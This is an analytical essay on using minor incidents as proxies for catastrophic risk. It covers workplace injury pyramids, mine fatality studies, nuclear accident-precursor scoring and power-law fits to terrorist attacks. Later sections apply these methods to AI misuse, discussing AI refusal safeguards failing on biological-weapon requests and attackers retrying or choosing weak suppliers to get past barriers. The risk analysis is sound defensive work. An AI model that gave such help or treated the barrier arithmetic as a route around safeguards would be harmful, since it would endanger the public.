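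Among major American airlines between January 1990 and March 1996, less serious events were a poor guide to passengers' risk of death. The correlation between an airline's record of incidents and that risk was −0.10, whereas a good proxy would have a strong positive correlation. Leaving out minor events should have helped, but the correlation was −0.29 for accidents and −0.34 for serious accidents alone. A passenger who chose an airline by its record of lesser events would therefore have gained nothing, although there were too few major airlines and fatal crashes to conclude that airlines with more accidents were safer.

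The trend over time was just as misleading. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, accidents and incidents per 100,000 American domestic flights doubled, while the risk of death per flight fell to a third. The risk of death per recorded event therefore fell about sixfold, either because crews and aircraft coped better with trouble or because airlines recorded more minor trouble.

### Injuries that could have been fatal

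Krause ran a safety consultancy whose clients had noticed that their injury rates were falling but their deaths were not. Seven of them, including ExxonMobil, Shell, Cargill and the shipping company Maersk, sponsored a study to find out why. The researchers collected 1,028 cases from 2008 and 2009, from companies that together had about a million workers and contractors. They read each account and asked whether the same event, if repeated, could realistically kill or permanently harm someone.

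Twenty-one percent of the reported cases might have been fatal. Raters applying the researchers' rules agreed with each other more than 90 percent of the time. The share of minor injuries that might have been fatal ranged from 10 percent at one company to 36 percent at another, so two companies with the same number of minor injuries could differ by a factor of 3.6 in the number of potentially fatal ones.

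This explains how an injury rate can fall while the risk of death stays the same. Suppose a company has 100 injuries a year, 21 of them potentially fatal. A campaign on lifting technique and tidy floors prevents half of the other 79. The total falls by about 40 percent, to roughly 60, but there are still 21 potentially fatal injuries.

The researchers also compared in detail the causes of 55 cases that were serious or could have been with those of 35 that could not have been. Failures in "life-saving" programmes, such as the rules for working at heights, accounted for 42 percent of the first group and none of the second. Human factors unconnected with those rules accounted for 11 percent of the first group and 74 percent of the second. The researchers concluded that serious and minor injuries have different causes, contrary to the common-cause hypothesis.

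That conclusion is partly built into the method. The researchers classed a case as serious if the situation looked deadly, and companies write life-saving rules for those same situations. A larger analysis of 457 cases has the same weakness. All 47 injuries involving safety controls, such as those for entering a confined space or locking off a machine, were classed as serious, but a rater would probably have done that because of the type of work. The analysis's statistical model classified 78 percent of cases correctly, but calling every case serious would have been right 70 percent of the time, since 319 of the 457 cases were classed as serious.

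The 21 percent is also a judgement about what might have happened. Testing it would require following many companies for years to see whether those with more potentially fatal injuries later had more deaths. Even so, the basic observation is hard to dispute. A bruise from a fall off scaffolding is a sign that a worker could die, and a back strain from lifting a box is not, though the two may look alike in an injury log.

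### Predicting deaths in American mines

The largest test of the pyramid gives it more support. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) used government records on 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012 to test whether the number of injuries and near misses at a mine in one year predicted a death there the next year. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one death in a year.

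They first looked at each kind of event separately, then put all four kinds into one model and adjusted for hours worked at the mine. The table shows how much one extra event multiplied the odds of a death the following year.

| One extra event in a year | Odds of a death next year, unadjusted | Adjusted for hours and other events |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | × 6.63 | × 1.37 |
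| Injury with lost or restricted days | × 1.10 | × 1.01 (not significant) |
| Injury needing only medical treatment | × 1.19 | × 1.01 (not significant) |
| Near miss | × 1.08 | × 1.02 |

Most of the effect in the unadjusted column disappears after the adjustment. A mine with a thousand workers will have more bruises and more deaths than a mine with ten, so the unadjusted numbers largely reflect size. After the adjustment, the researchers could not detect a link between the two middle layers of the pyramid and deaths, but each additional near miss was still associated with 2 percent higher odds of a death. A mine with 20 more near misses than another of the same size would have about 50 percent higher odds, if the model holds over that range.

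The strength of the relationship depended on how Yorio and Moore divided the injuries. The pyramid was clearer when they grouped mines by total working days lost. After adjusting for hours, mines that had lost more than 100 days had 2.69 times the odds of a death the next year, compared with mines that had lost none. The odds were 1.75 times as high for mines with 17 to 100 lost days, and not significantly different for mines with 1 to 16. The researchers tried several ways of dividing the days before settling on these groups, so the neat pattern deserves some suspicion. They concluded that no fixed ratio exists.

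Near misses predicted deaths and ordinary injuries did not, probably because the near misses that mines must report are the kinds that can kill. Mines do not have to report every stumble, but they must report unplanned roof falls, fires, floods, explosions and failures of hoisting equipment even when nobody is hurt. About three quarters of the near misses in the data were falls of rock from the roof or the working face, which Yorio and Moore note could easily have killed someone.

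Near misses and deaths may also be correlated because both are more common in some types of mine. The model adjusted for working hours but not for whether the mine was an underground coal mine or a gravel pit. Almost half of the mines produced sand and gravel, and such sites usually have no roof to fall. Underground mines could have more roof falls and also more deaths from other hazards, even if roof falls are not a useful warning of those deaths.

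In *Heinrich Revisited*, Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020) went back to the same data and listed the causes. The table shows some of the most common ones. "Powered haulage" covers equipment such as trucks and conveyor belts.

| Cause | Share of deaths | Share of injuries with lost or restricted days | Share of near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered haulage | 28.9% | 10.0% | 0.4% |
| Machinery | 18.8% | 11.3% | Under 0.3% |
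| Slip or fall | 9.8% | 24.7% | Under 0.3% |
| Roof fall | 8.8% | 3.4% | 73.2% |
| Handling material | Under 1.4% | 33.7% | Under 0.3% |

Counting injuries would lead a manager to start with lifting and carrying, which caused a third of the injuries and almost none of the deaths, while counting near misses would lead a manager to focus almost entirely on roofs. Neither method would give enough attention to haulage, which caused the most deaths. A truck that narrowly misses a miner is a near miss in the ordinary sense, but mines don't have to report it, so it is missing from the data.

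This is strong evidence against the common-cause hypothesis across a whole industry, although the wider literature is mixed. Yorio and Moore cite a 1998 article by the Finnish researchers Saloniemi and Oksanen as evidence that accidents of different severity have distinct causes. They also cite a 2004 study by Wright and van der Schaaf, which found consistent causes for minor and severe events on British railways. That consistency may be partly because railways have a narrower range of hazards than mining.

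Minor events could predict deaths even if the two have different immediate causes. A badly run mine may have both cluttered walkways and faulty brakes, so its sprains are a sign of trouble even though trucks don't cause them. Moore and colleagues go further and argue that efforts to reduce near misses should be expected to reduce deaths whether or not the causes are the same, perhaps because such efforts improve a mine's safety culture. Their data can't show this, because they compared mines as they were and did not test what happens when a mine sets out to lower its count. If the managers tidy the walkways and ignore the brakes, sprains will fall but the trucks will be just as dangerous. CAST showed with heart drugs that a measurement can identify who is at risk and still be the wrong thing to treat.

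A follow-up study weakens the evidence for the pyramid. Yorio, Haas and colleagues (2020), in *Lagging or leading*, studied 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017, which overlaps with the earlier study's period, and adjusted for hours throughout. Each extra near miss raised the odds of a death the next year by 3 percent, and each lesser injury raised them by 2 to 4 percent. Disabling injuries, by far the best predictor in the earlier study, no longer had a significant effect. But the estimate is imprecise because disabling injuries are rare (about 1,000 in 12 years), so an effect as large as in the first study is still possible.

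The researchers also tested whether deaths predict near misses. After a year with a death, a mine reported 67 percent more near misses than would otherwise be expected. The mine may have remained dangerous, or the death may have made people more careful to report. If more careful reporting explains the increase, a rising count of near misses could mean that a mine was becoming safer.

### The Texas City explosion

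None of these studies really tests whether minor accidents predict disasters. The seven-company study was designed to study single deaths, so it excluded fires and explosions that killed several people. The mining studies count the 2010 explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine, which killed 29 people, as one fatal event, the same as one worker's fatal fall from a ladder. There were good statistical reasons for this, but it leaves the most severe accidents to be studied one at a time.

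The best-known example is the explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City on March 23, 2005. Workers restarting a unit used to make petrol put far too much liquid into a distillation tower. The tower overflowed into a vent system, and a cloud of vapour escaped from a stack and ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured about 180.

Krause lists several recent disasters, including Texas City and the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion, and writes that in virtually every case the company's recordable injury rate had been low or improving for years. An executive asked about safety shortly before such a disaster would probably have said it was going very well.

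The injury rate accurately measured how often people got hurt, but in an ordinary year most refinery injuries come from trips, strains, cuts and burns. An overfilled tower that workers drain in time hurts nobody, so it adds nothing to the rate. If a refinery halved its sprains and doubled these near misses, its injury rate would fall.

Earlier near misses at Texas City were better indicators of the explosion hazard than injury rates. Operators had let the level in the tower rise too high during previous start-ups, and the same stack had released flammable vapour before. Engineers call the control of such hazards process safety, to distinguish it from the personal safety that injury rates measure. A company can track process safety through leaks, failed alarms, overdue equipment tests and departures from safe operating limits, without waiting for anyone to get hurt.

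Picking cases in hindsight weakens the evidence from lists of disasters that followed good injury records. Injury rates were falling across American industry, so most companies that avoided a disaster could have reported the same improvement. Texas City therefore shows that a low injury rate is compatible with extreme danger from a hazard that rarely causes minor injuries, but not that a low rate is a bad sign.

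A misleading proxy can also draw attention away from better evidence. In Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, Michael Taubitz, a former global safety director at General Motors, recalls that in the late 1980s he and his colleagues noticed that what was killing workers had nothing to do with sprains and strains. Heinrich's triangle was "a huge barrier" when they tried to persuade senior managers. Many people in the industry believed that deaths would disappear if minor injuries came close to zero.

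### Ratios within one hazard

Defenders of Heinrich answer that critics have attacked a crude version of his idea. On their reading, he was comparing harmless falls with serious falls, and never meant that a company could prevent explosions by reducing back strains. The second edition gives this reading some support. It described the 330 accidents as similar and "of the same kind", whereas the first had claimed that they all had the same cause.

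Manuele regards the changes in wording as a reason for distrust because Heinrich never explained them or mentioned new data. He also gives the counterexample of a construction worker who rides a hoist to the tenth floor, backs into an unguarded opening within minutes and falls to his death. Under Heinrich's ratio, the worker would have had a 10 in 11 chance of avoiding injury.

This is a good argument against applying the 300-29-1 ratio to every hazard, but it doesn't refute the narrower idea. Falls from the tenth floor have their own ratio, with almost no harmless falls for each death. For such a hazard, the useful precursors come before the fall, such as unguarded openings or workers who notice the edge just in time.

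The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Manuele calls Heinrich's premises myths, but accepts that frequent accidents may predict severe ones if a source of high energy is present, such as a vehicle or an electrical contact. According to Rebbitt, Paul Difford, who wrote a reply defending Heinrich, also rejects the idea that cutting minor injuries cuts major ones in proportion, and doubts that any universal ratio would apply to a specific company. Difford objects that nobody has proved Heinrich wrong, but this is a weak defence because the original data are missing and the person proposing a ratio has to provide the evidence for it.

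The safety scientist Andrew Hale set out the most useful version of the narrower idea in 2001. He argued that the belief in common causes makes sense within one accident scenario, meaning one kind of harm reached by one kind of route, but becomes a myth when applied to all accidents together. Investigators should therefore sort events by scenario before looking for shared causes. The two crews that misread their approach to the same mountain in 1974 were in the same scenario, so the first crew's escape was a warning about the second crew's crash, while a passenger's slip on the aircraft steps that week would not have been.

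Even within a single scenario, the ratio changes when the barriers change. If a building company gives everyone a safety harness, more of its falls will end harmlessly and the number of near misses per death will rise. Rebbitt recommends that each organisation work out its own ratios and watch for changes. A sudden shift might mean that protection has failed, or that a contractor has stopped reporting.

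Someone choosing a proxy should sort incidents by the harm they could have caused, not the harm they did cause. In *A New Paradigm for Fatality Prevention*, Krause compares two workers with the same minor cut, one from brushing against a desk and the other from falling from a height. Only the fall is a precursor of a death, even though a doctor would treat both workers the same way.

Sorting deliberate attacks the same way gives unfamiliar results. A hoaxer who mails harmless powder can close a building and make the national news with no chance of causing an epidemic. A trained microbiologist who tries to produce a dangerous virus and quietly fails could have caused a catastrophe, but the failure disrupts nothing. The toxin attacks that make up the recent biological cases in the Maryland database fall in between. They are reasonable evidence about future toxin attacks but poor evidence about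 an engineered pandemic, because toxins are not contagious and making them requires different skills.

Sorting also changes how to read totals from AI companies. Suppose one company bans 100 accounts for seeking help with biological weapons and another bans 40. If the proportion of potentially catastrophic cases varied as much as it did among the seven multinationals, the first company might have 10 such cases and the second 14, so ranking them by total bans would put them in the wrong order.

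Judging what an event could have become is much easier for workplace hazards than for attempts to build a biological weapon. People know that falls from heights can kill, but nobody has a comparable record of which failed weapon attempts were close to working. Even when two experts agree that a case was dangerous, they may be relying on the same mistaken assumption.

The other difficulty is that sorting leaves few cases in each group. Moore and colleagues had 772 deaths and 13 years of records from more than 27,000 mines, but they did not run their models separately for each cause of accident because the groups would have had too few deaths for a meaningful analysis. An analyst who sorts attempts at catastrophic misuse by scenario may have two or three cases in each group and no catastrophes in any of them. That may be enough to find a barrier that needs repair, but it is far too little to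 calculate a ratio.

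## How nuclear regulators turn near misses into probabilities

Nuclear engineers also have too few accidents to calculate a ratio, so they estimate how likely each near miss was to have become an accident. A fire in the control cables therefore counts for far more than a stuck valve with three working backups. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done this since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor Program, the most developed attempt to weight near misses instead of counting them. The NRC still reports the results every year and released its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* in June 2026.

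The programme tracks the risk of core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and starts to break down. Core damage is itself a proxy for harm to the public, because the containment building around the reactor may keep the radioactive material inside. The programme's records go back to 1969 and include only one case of core damage, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

### From an event report to a probability

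The process starts with the event reports that plants must by law send to the NRC. The NRC has permanent inspectors at every plant who would readily notice a missing report. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a contractor reviews 100 to 200 reports a year and uses a checklist to reject about 85 percent. A report passes if it describes, for example, a loss of outside electrical power, the failure of a safety system, or an emergency shutdown with complications. Reviewers can also pass any other event that they judge, from experience, could have led to core damage.

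An analyst then places the event on an event tree, a branching diagram that starts with a disturbance, such as a loss of outside power. The tree splits at each safety function according to whether that function works or fails, and every path ends with either a safe reactor or core damage. The chance of failure at each branch comes from a more detailed model of the pumps, valves and operators involved.

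Next, the analyst changes the tree to match the event. Whatever failed gets a failure probability of 1, and everything else keeps its normal failure rate. Suppose a plant loses outside power and has two backup generators, each of which fails 1 time in 50. If both fail, workers restore power too late 1 time in 10. If the failures are independent, the chance of core damage is 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10, or 1 in 25,000. If one generator failed during the event, the chance rises to 1/50 × 1/10, or 1 in 500. That is 50 times as high, even though the reactor may survive in both cases.

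Analysts account for the chance that what went right could have gone wrong. In March 2010, a fire at the H. B. Robinson plant cut off cooling to the seals on the pumps that circulate the reactor's coolant. Operators restored cooling to the seals after 13 minutes, about when the seals become much more likely to leak. The NRC's *Results, Trends, and Insights of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* explains that analysts still assumed an 80 percent chance that operators would fail to restore it in time. This assumption helped raise the estimated chance of core damage to 4 in 10,000.

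When equipment is broken but nothing else goes wrong, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted, counting at most one year. Either kind of event is a precursor if the result is at least 1 in 1 million, although a stricter test excludes routine shutdowns. The NRC calls a precursor important at 1 in 10,000 and significant at 1 in 1,000. Its list of significant precursors has 57 entries, 47 of them from before 1982.

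The most recent case is from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in February 2002. No accident had begun, but the plant had several faults, which were found on different dates. Nozzles in the lid of the reactor vessel had cracked and were leaking, and the lid had deteriorated, which made a sudden loss of coolant more likely. After such a loss, the plant would have had to collect the spilled water in a sump and pump it back into the reactor. But the sump's screens might have clogged, and the high-pressure pumps might have broken down while recirculating the water.

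The NRC estimated that these faults together raised the probability of core damage by 0.006, or about 1 in 170. Suppose, using made-up numbers for illustration, that the lid or a nozzle had a 1 in 10 chance of giving way within the year, and that the faulty cooling equipment would have failed in 6 out of 100 such accidents. Multiplying these gives 0.006. If the cooling equipment had been sound and failed only 1 time in 1,000, the probability would have been 0.0001. An analyst who scored the lid and the sump separately would have missed most of the danger, because a bad sump matters little at a plant that is very unlikely to lose its coolant.

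*Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) gives the international guideline for older plants as no more than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of operation. By the NRC's estimate, the faults at Davis-Besse added as much risk of core damage as 60 years of operation at that limit.

The stuck valve at the same plant in 1977, which foreshadowed Three Mile Island, is also on the list, at 1 in 1,000. This suggests the method could have flagged it if the programme had existed then. However, it was one of 15 significant precursors from 1977 and 1978, and most of the others scored higher.

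### The first estimate and its critics

In *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, Minarick and Kukielka (1982) applied an early version of the method to events from 1969 to 1979. They screened about 19,400 reports, studied 529 in detail and identified 169 precursors, 52 of which they considered significant. They estimated 0.0017 to 0.0045 cases of severe core damage per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year), a range that includes Sattison's figure of 0.0023.

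Three events dominate the estimate. The probabilities of the 52 significant events add up to about 1.9, and dividing by the 432 reactor-years in the study gives 0.0045, the top of the range. Three Mile Island, which counts as 1 because the core was damaged, makes up about half the total. A 1975 cable fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama adds 0.39, and a 1978 instrument failure at the Rancho Seco plant in California adds 0.25. The other 49 events together contribute less than a sixth.

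An analyst could have reached a similar estimate without counting the near misses, since one accident in 432 reactor-years is a rate of 0.0023 per reactor-year. The near misses at most doubled that figure. William Cottrell, director of the centre that carried out the study, warned in the preface that the estimate might be two or three times too low, or ten to a hundred times too high.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, reviewed the study and considered it far too pessimistic. Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983) discuss INPO's objections in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*. They worked for the contractor that had done much of the original study, so they were not neutral, but they conceded several points.

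The largest disagreement in absolute terms was over Browns Ferry, where a worker checking for air leaks with a candle started the fire. The fire damaged the cables for all of one reactor's emergency cooling equipment. To keep the core covered, the operators needed either a pump strong enough to force water in at high pressure or a way to lower the pressure so that weaker pumps could work. The table shows the chance that each option would fail.

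| Failure | Precursor study | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| No high-pressure water supply | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Pressure stays too high | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| No low-pressure water supply | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Core damage, using the full event tree | 0.39 | Below 0.0036 |

The study's first three numbers give 1.0 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1), or about 0.33, and later branches, such as a failure of long-term cooling, bring the total to 0.39. INPO's numbers give 0.05 × (0.06 + 0.94 × 0.01), or about 0.0035. The study's total is more than 100 times INPO's result.

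Most of that difference comes from the first row. The study treated the high-pressure supply as lost. INPO gave credit for repairs in progress and for a set of small pumps that normally serve the control rods. These pumps kept working throughout the fire, and Basin and colleagues agreed that the pumps could probably have supplied enough water. Lochbaum (2015), in *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, is more sympathetic to the higher estimate because the workers relied on improvised power connections and less thoroughly tested equipment, and a single mistake could have defeated them. INPO was right that the pumps were a real barrier, but nobody had good data on how often such improvisation succeeds.

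INPO's estimates were lower for all but one of the events it reassessed. For Rancho Seco, it replaced the study's 0.25 with less than 0.0004. The near misses add up to about 0.9 on the study's figures, almost as much as the real accident, but with INPO's figures they add up to about 0.03 and barely affect the estimate.

The study also pooled data from very different plants. The reliability of one important backup, the system that supplies water to the steam generators when the main pumps stop, varied by up to a factor of 100. INPO also objected to adding a real accident, Three Mile Island, to the probabilities of accidents that did not happen. The addition is reasonable in principle, but the study allowed for luck only in the near misses. Wheatley and colleagues note that the stuck valve at Three Mile Island could have closed, so the same circumstances would not always have led to core damage.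 The study should therefore have counted the accident as a probability below one. The double counting that Johnson and Rasmuson identified raises the total further.

Basin and colleagues concluded that the method was good enough to rank events, but that the total was only a rough indicator of the industry's past performance.

### Trends in the results

The events of 1980 and 1981 gave an estimate of 0.00016 per reactor-year, about 14 times lower than Sattison's figure for the previous period. Sattison credits safety improvements for the drop, but another important reason is that the three largest events all happened before 1980. Without them, the 52 significant events would have given about 0.0007, roughly four times the later estimate. The first period had three such events in 11 years, so a two-year period could easily have had none even if nothing had improved.

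Some of the improvement was probably real. After Three Mile Island, for example, many plants had to be able to run at least one backup feedwater pump during a loss of AC power, which addressed a dangerous combination of failures. But two years of data cannot show how much of the 14-fold fall came from such changes.

Sattison warns against reading trends from the early reports, mainly because the programme's methods changed. The first event trees covered only four kinds of disturbance and made little distinction between plants. Analysts used plant-specific models from the 1994 events onwards. The new threshold of 1 in 1 million also cut the number of precursors in the main results for 1987 from 63 to 33.

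The number of reports also fell, from 3,861 in 1981 to 370 in the 2013 fiscal year according to Lochbaum, mainly because the NRC had stopped requiring reports of many minor events. As a result, the share of candidate events that became precursors was higher in 2013 (3.7 percent) than from 1969 to 2005 (0.42 percent). This roughly ninefold rise does not mean that the plants had become nine times as dangerous.

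The NRC believes that its early counts were too low, because the original screening usually excluded a single equipment failure if a backup remained. But simplified calculations may have exaggerated the risk from some early events. The NRC now concludes that American plants have become much safer since 1969, but it advises using other evidence as well.

Even with more consistent methods, the number of precursors can be misleading. It showed no significant trend between 2003 and 2012, but the number of important precursors rose from one in 2003–2009 to seven in 2010–2012. The NRC therefore also calculates an index by adding up the precursors' probabilities for each year and dividing by the number of reactor-years. In 2012 the index was relatively high, although there were slightly fewer precursors than usual.

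A year that looked safe at the time may look worse a decade later, because the index for that year can rise when somebody finds an old fault. Of the precursors from 2003 to 2012, 27 percent involved faults that had existed for at least ten years, some since the plant was built.

In 2024, plants submitted 165 reports and the NRC identified 10 precursors, one of them through an inspection rather than a report. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of the 74, both losses of outside power, account for about 65 percent of the total risk, although a simple count would give them less than 3 percent of the weight.

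Lochbaum doubts that the programme makes plants safer because, in his experience, engineers have already made or planned the necessary repairs by the time the NRC finishes an analysis. The NRC has since sped up its analyses. It also uses them to correct its risk models, which is useful even when the repairs are already complete.

### Comparison with actual accidents

The best test of the estimates would be to compare them with later accidents, but there have been very few. Wheatley and colleagues count five reactors with core damage in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima Daiichi. That is a rate of one per 3,000 reactor-years, with a 95 percent confidence interval from one per 10,000 to one per 1,000.

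The estimate from American precursors since 1980 is about 0.00006 cases of core damage per reactor-year. At that rate, 0.2 accidents would be expected over the 3,440 reactor-years in that period. There were none, but this is only weak evidence for the estimate, because even if the true rate had been ten times as high, there would still have been about a 13 percent chance of seeing no accidents.

The method did worse in Asia. Excluding the events of the 2011 tsunami, precursors in Japan, South Korea and India suggest a rate of about 0.00014 damaged cores per reactor-year, similar to the estimates for the United States and western Europe. That rate predicts 0.4 damaged cores over the region's 2,800 reactor-years, but the tsunami damaged three. The estimate for Asia is rough because Wheatley and colleagues had to convert scores on an international severity scale into probabilities. The larger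 problem is that years of ordinary equipment failures provide little information about a wave that disables several barriers at once.

The event trees are also incomplete. Wheatley and colleagues cite an NRC finding that its models did not capture 30 percent of US precursors between 2000 and 2010, even though engineers had been refining such models for decades and had detailed plans of every plant.

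### Applying the method to misuse

In principle, an analyst could score a misuse case the same way. If an AI model gave someone dangerous help it should have refused, the analyst would set the refusal safeguard to "failed" and estimate the chance that every remaining barrier would have failed too. How well this would work depends on how closely an attack path resembles a nuclear plant.

A government could partly reproduce the reporting system by requiring AI companies and laboratory suppliers to report serious cases, but these businesses can report only what they notice. A nuclear plant's owner controls all the equipment and has government inspectors on site, whereas a plotter may use an AI model on a private computer and buy from a supplier abroad. The NRC's programme also provides no example of how to score a deliberate threat, because it leaves out security-related reports. In 2024 it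 excluded a security failing at the Millstone plant because the failing had not raised the risk of core damage.

Analysts could list the barriers along one attack path at a time. The risk model for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland contains more than 200 kinds of initiating event and over 21,000 basic events, such as equipment failures and human errors. An event tree for misuse could be much simpler, with branches for the AI model's safeguards, the supplier's checks, production, release and police detection. It would show which barriers a plot had passed and how many remained.

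Analysts cannot build a complete set of such trees. One of Sattison's conditions for a good precursor programme is a risk assessment mature enough for analysts to be confident that they have identified the possible accident sequences. Nuclear power only partly meets this condition. Attackers can invent new sequences, and the estimate omits any path that nobody has drawn, however dangerous.

Failure rates are available for some barriers but not others. A nuclear plant tests its backup generators every month or so, which gives engineers a record of how often the generators fail. Similarly, testers can try to get past an AI model's safeguards or place suspicious orders with suppliers. The results would apply only to attackers about as skilled as the testers, and they would go out of date when the company changed the model. Failure rates for producing a weapon are much harder to estimate. There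 are few real attempts to learn from and nobody can responsibly run hundreds of realistic trials, so experts would have to guess. Two groups of specialists disagreed by a factor of 100 about the Browns Ferry fire, even though it was well documented and they understood the plant. Estimates for an unfamiliar weapon programme could easily be further apart.

The hardest difference to model is that attackers adapt. Generators fail more or less at random, so an average failure rate is a sensible input. But if four of five suppliers miss 1 percent of suspicious orders and the fifth misses 50 percent, a buyer who chooses at random gets through about 11 percent of the time, while one who knows the weak supplier gets through half the time. Persistence also raises an attacker's chance of success. If a barrier stops 99 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has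 a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once.

An analyst can allow for some of this by using the weakest supplier's failure rate and assuming many attempts, which gives a cautious upper estimate for a known path. The estimate cannot show how much a particular attacker knows, or what the attacker will do after a company repairs the weak point. Analysts can study these questions with models of the attacker's choices, like the one by Paté-Cornell and Guikema, but such models depend on assumptions about intentions that nobody can check against a failure record.

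Ranking cases is more realistic than estimating an absolute probability, as Basin and colleagues found for reactors. Suppose an AI model wrongly helps two people, and both then order materials. The supplier refuses the first order and ships the second. If suppliers normally stop nine out of ten such orders, the first had a 1 in 10 chance of getting through, so the second case is ten times as dangerous. This ratio holds as long as both people would be equally likely to cause a catastrophe once they had the materials. They may not be, since getting past the supplier could be a sign of either more skill or an innocent purpose. An investigator would still have a good reason to look at the second case first.

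## Estimating the largest attacks from smaller ones

A purely statistical method doesn't require the analyst to guess how often each barrier fails. The analyst sorts past attacks by the number of people they killed, fits a curve to how quickly attacks become rarer as they become deadlier, and extends the curve beyond the deadliest attack on record. This method uses smaller successful attacks, rather than failed plots, as the proxy for a catastrophe.

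### Power laws and extreme values

Most deadly terrorist attacks kill a few people, but a very small number kill hundreds or thousands. Statisticians often describe such data with a power law, in which multiplying the size of an event by a fixed factor always divides its frequency by a fixed factor. Many other quantities, such as people's heights, stay close to an average. According to *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007), if Americans' heights followed a power law with roughly the present average, nearly 60,000 people would be as tall as the tallest man on record (2.72 metres), and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

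For attacks, the formula is:

*share of severe attacks that kill at least x people = (m / x)^(α − 1)*

Here *m* is the death toll at which the pattern begins, and a severe attack is one that kills at least *m* people. The exponent *α* sets how quickly attacks become rarer as the death toll rises. If *α* is 2.4, attacks that kill at least twice a given number of people are about 38 percent as common as attacks that kill at least that number, and attacks that kill at least ten times as many are 4 percent as common.

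*Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) uses this formula to roughly estimate how likely an attack as large as that of 11 September 2001 was. Its database records 2,749 deaths in the New York attack, and includes 994 attacks between 1968 and 2007 that each killed at least 10 people. With an exponent of 2.4, about 1 in 2,600 attacks that kill at least 10 people should kill 2,749 or more. On average, 994 attacks would then include 0.38 of that size, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.38), or 32 percent. The table repeats the calculation with slightly different exponents, and for an attack that kills a million people.

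| Exponent | Share of severe attacks that kill 2,749 or more | Chance of at least one in 994 | Chance of at least one that kills a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 1 in 850 | 69% | 0.1% |
| 2.4 | 1 in 2,600 | 32% | 0.01% |
| 2.6 | 1 in 8,000 | 12% | 0.001% |

Changing the exponent by 0.2 moves the chance of a September 11-sized attack from 32 percent to either 12 or 69 percent, depending on the direction. For an attack that kills a million people, the chances in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 100. A small error in the exponent matters more the further the analyst extends the curve beyond the data.

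Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values, gives a more general reason to study the tail of a distribution separately. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), a study of deaths in wars, relies on a theorem by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan. Under this theorem, for a large class of distributions, the values above a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, whatever happens below the threshold. This family of curves includes power laws, curves that fall much faster, and curves with a maximum value. The theorem doesn't determine which of these applies or how high the threshold has to be, so the analyst has to work out both from the few largest events.

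### Terrorist attacks since 1968

Clauset and colleagues analysed a database of more than 28,000 terrorist attacks between 1968 and June 2006, of which 9,101 killed at least one person. Above 12 deaths, a power law with an exponent of 2.38 fitted the data well. The pattern held after the Cold War ended and many terrorist groups disappeared, and in both rich and poor countries. They therefore argued that the largest attacks need no different explanation from ordinary ones.

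The exponent was less stable than the general shape. It stayed around 2 for the first 30 years and then rose to about 2.5 after 1998, when the database began to include many more domestic attacks. The change probably came from the record-keeping rather than from a change in terrorists' behavior, but it was larger than the whole range in the table above.

*Common Statistical Patterns in Urban Terrorism* (2019) later found that deaths per attack also followed a power law in 2002 to 2014 data from a different database, the Global Terrorism Database, even for individual cities.

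Clauset and Woodard wanted to know whether September 11 was a freak event or one that the record of other attacks should lead people to expect. They took 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 and removed September 11, so the largest remaining attack was a truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, that killed about 500 people. They then drew 10,000 random samples from the list, fitted a power law to each, and calculated the chance of at least one attack with 2,749 or more deaths. They also tried the log-normal and the stretched exponential, two curves that eventually fall faster than a power law but fit the existing data about equally well.

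Their estimates ranged from 11 to 35 percent, and they concluded that September 11 was not a statistical outlier. With the Global Terrorism Database, which defines terrorism more broadly, the power-law estimate rose to 53 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 12 to 85 percent.

For the decade from 2012 to 2021, Clauset and Woodard forecast a 19 to 46 percent chance of another such attack if the number of deadly attacks stayed at about 2,000 a year. The chance was 4 to 12 percent with 400 attacks a year, and 64 to 94 percent with 10,000. The number of attacks mattered even more than the choice of curve. One decade could hardly test the forecast for 2,000 attacks a year, because under all three curves a decade without such an attack was more likely than not.

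### Disagreement over the tail

The journal published the paper with six comments, each titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. In one, Reich and Porter (2013) fitted the generalised Pareto distribution to the same attacks, again without September 11, and their estimates varied widely with the threshold.

| Curve | Attacks used | Chance of a September 11-sized attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
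|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, from 10 deaths | 994 | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, threshold re-estimated each time | Varies | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential, from 10 deaths | 994 | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal, from 10 deaths | 994 | 11% | 6–17% |
| Generalised Pareto, above 10 deaths | 853 | 9% | 3–18% |
| Generalised Pareto, above 50 deaths | 102 | 1% | 0–7% |
| Generalised Pareto, above 100 deaths | 33 | Almost 0 | 0–0.2% |

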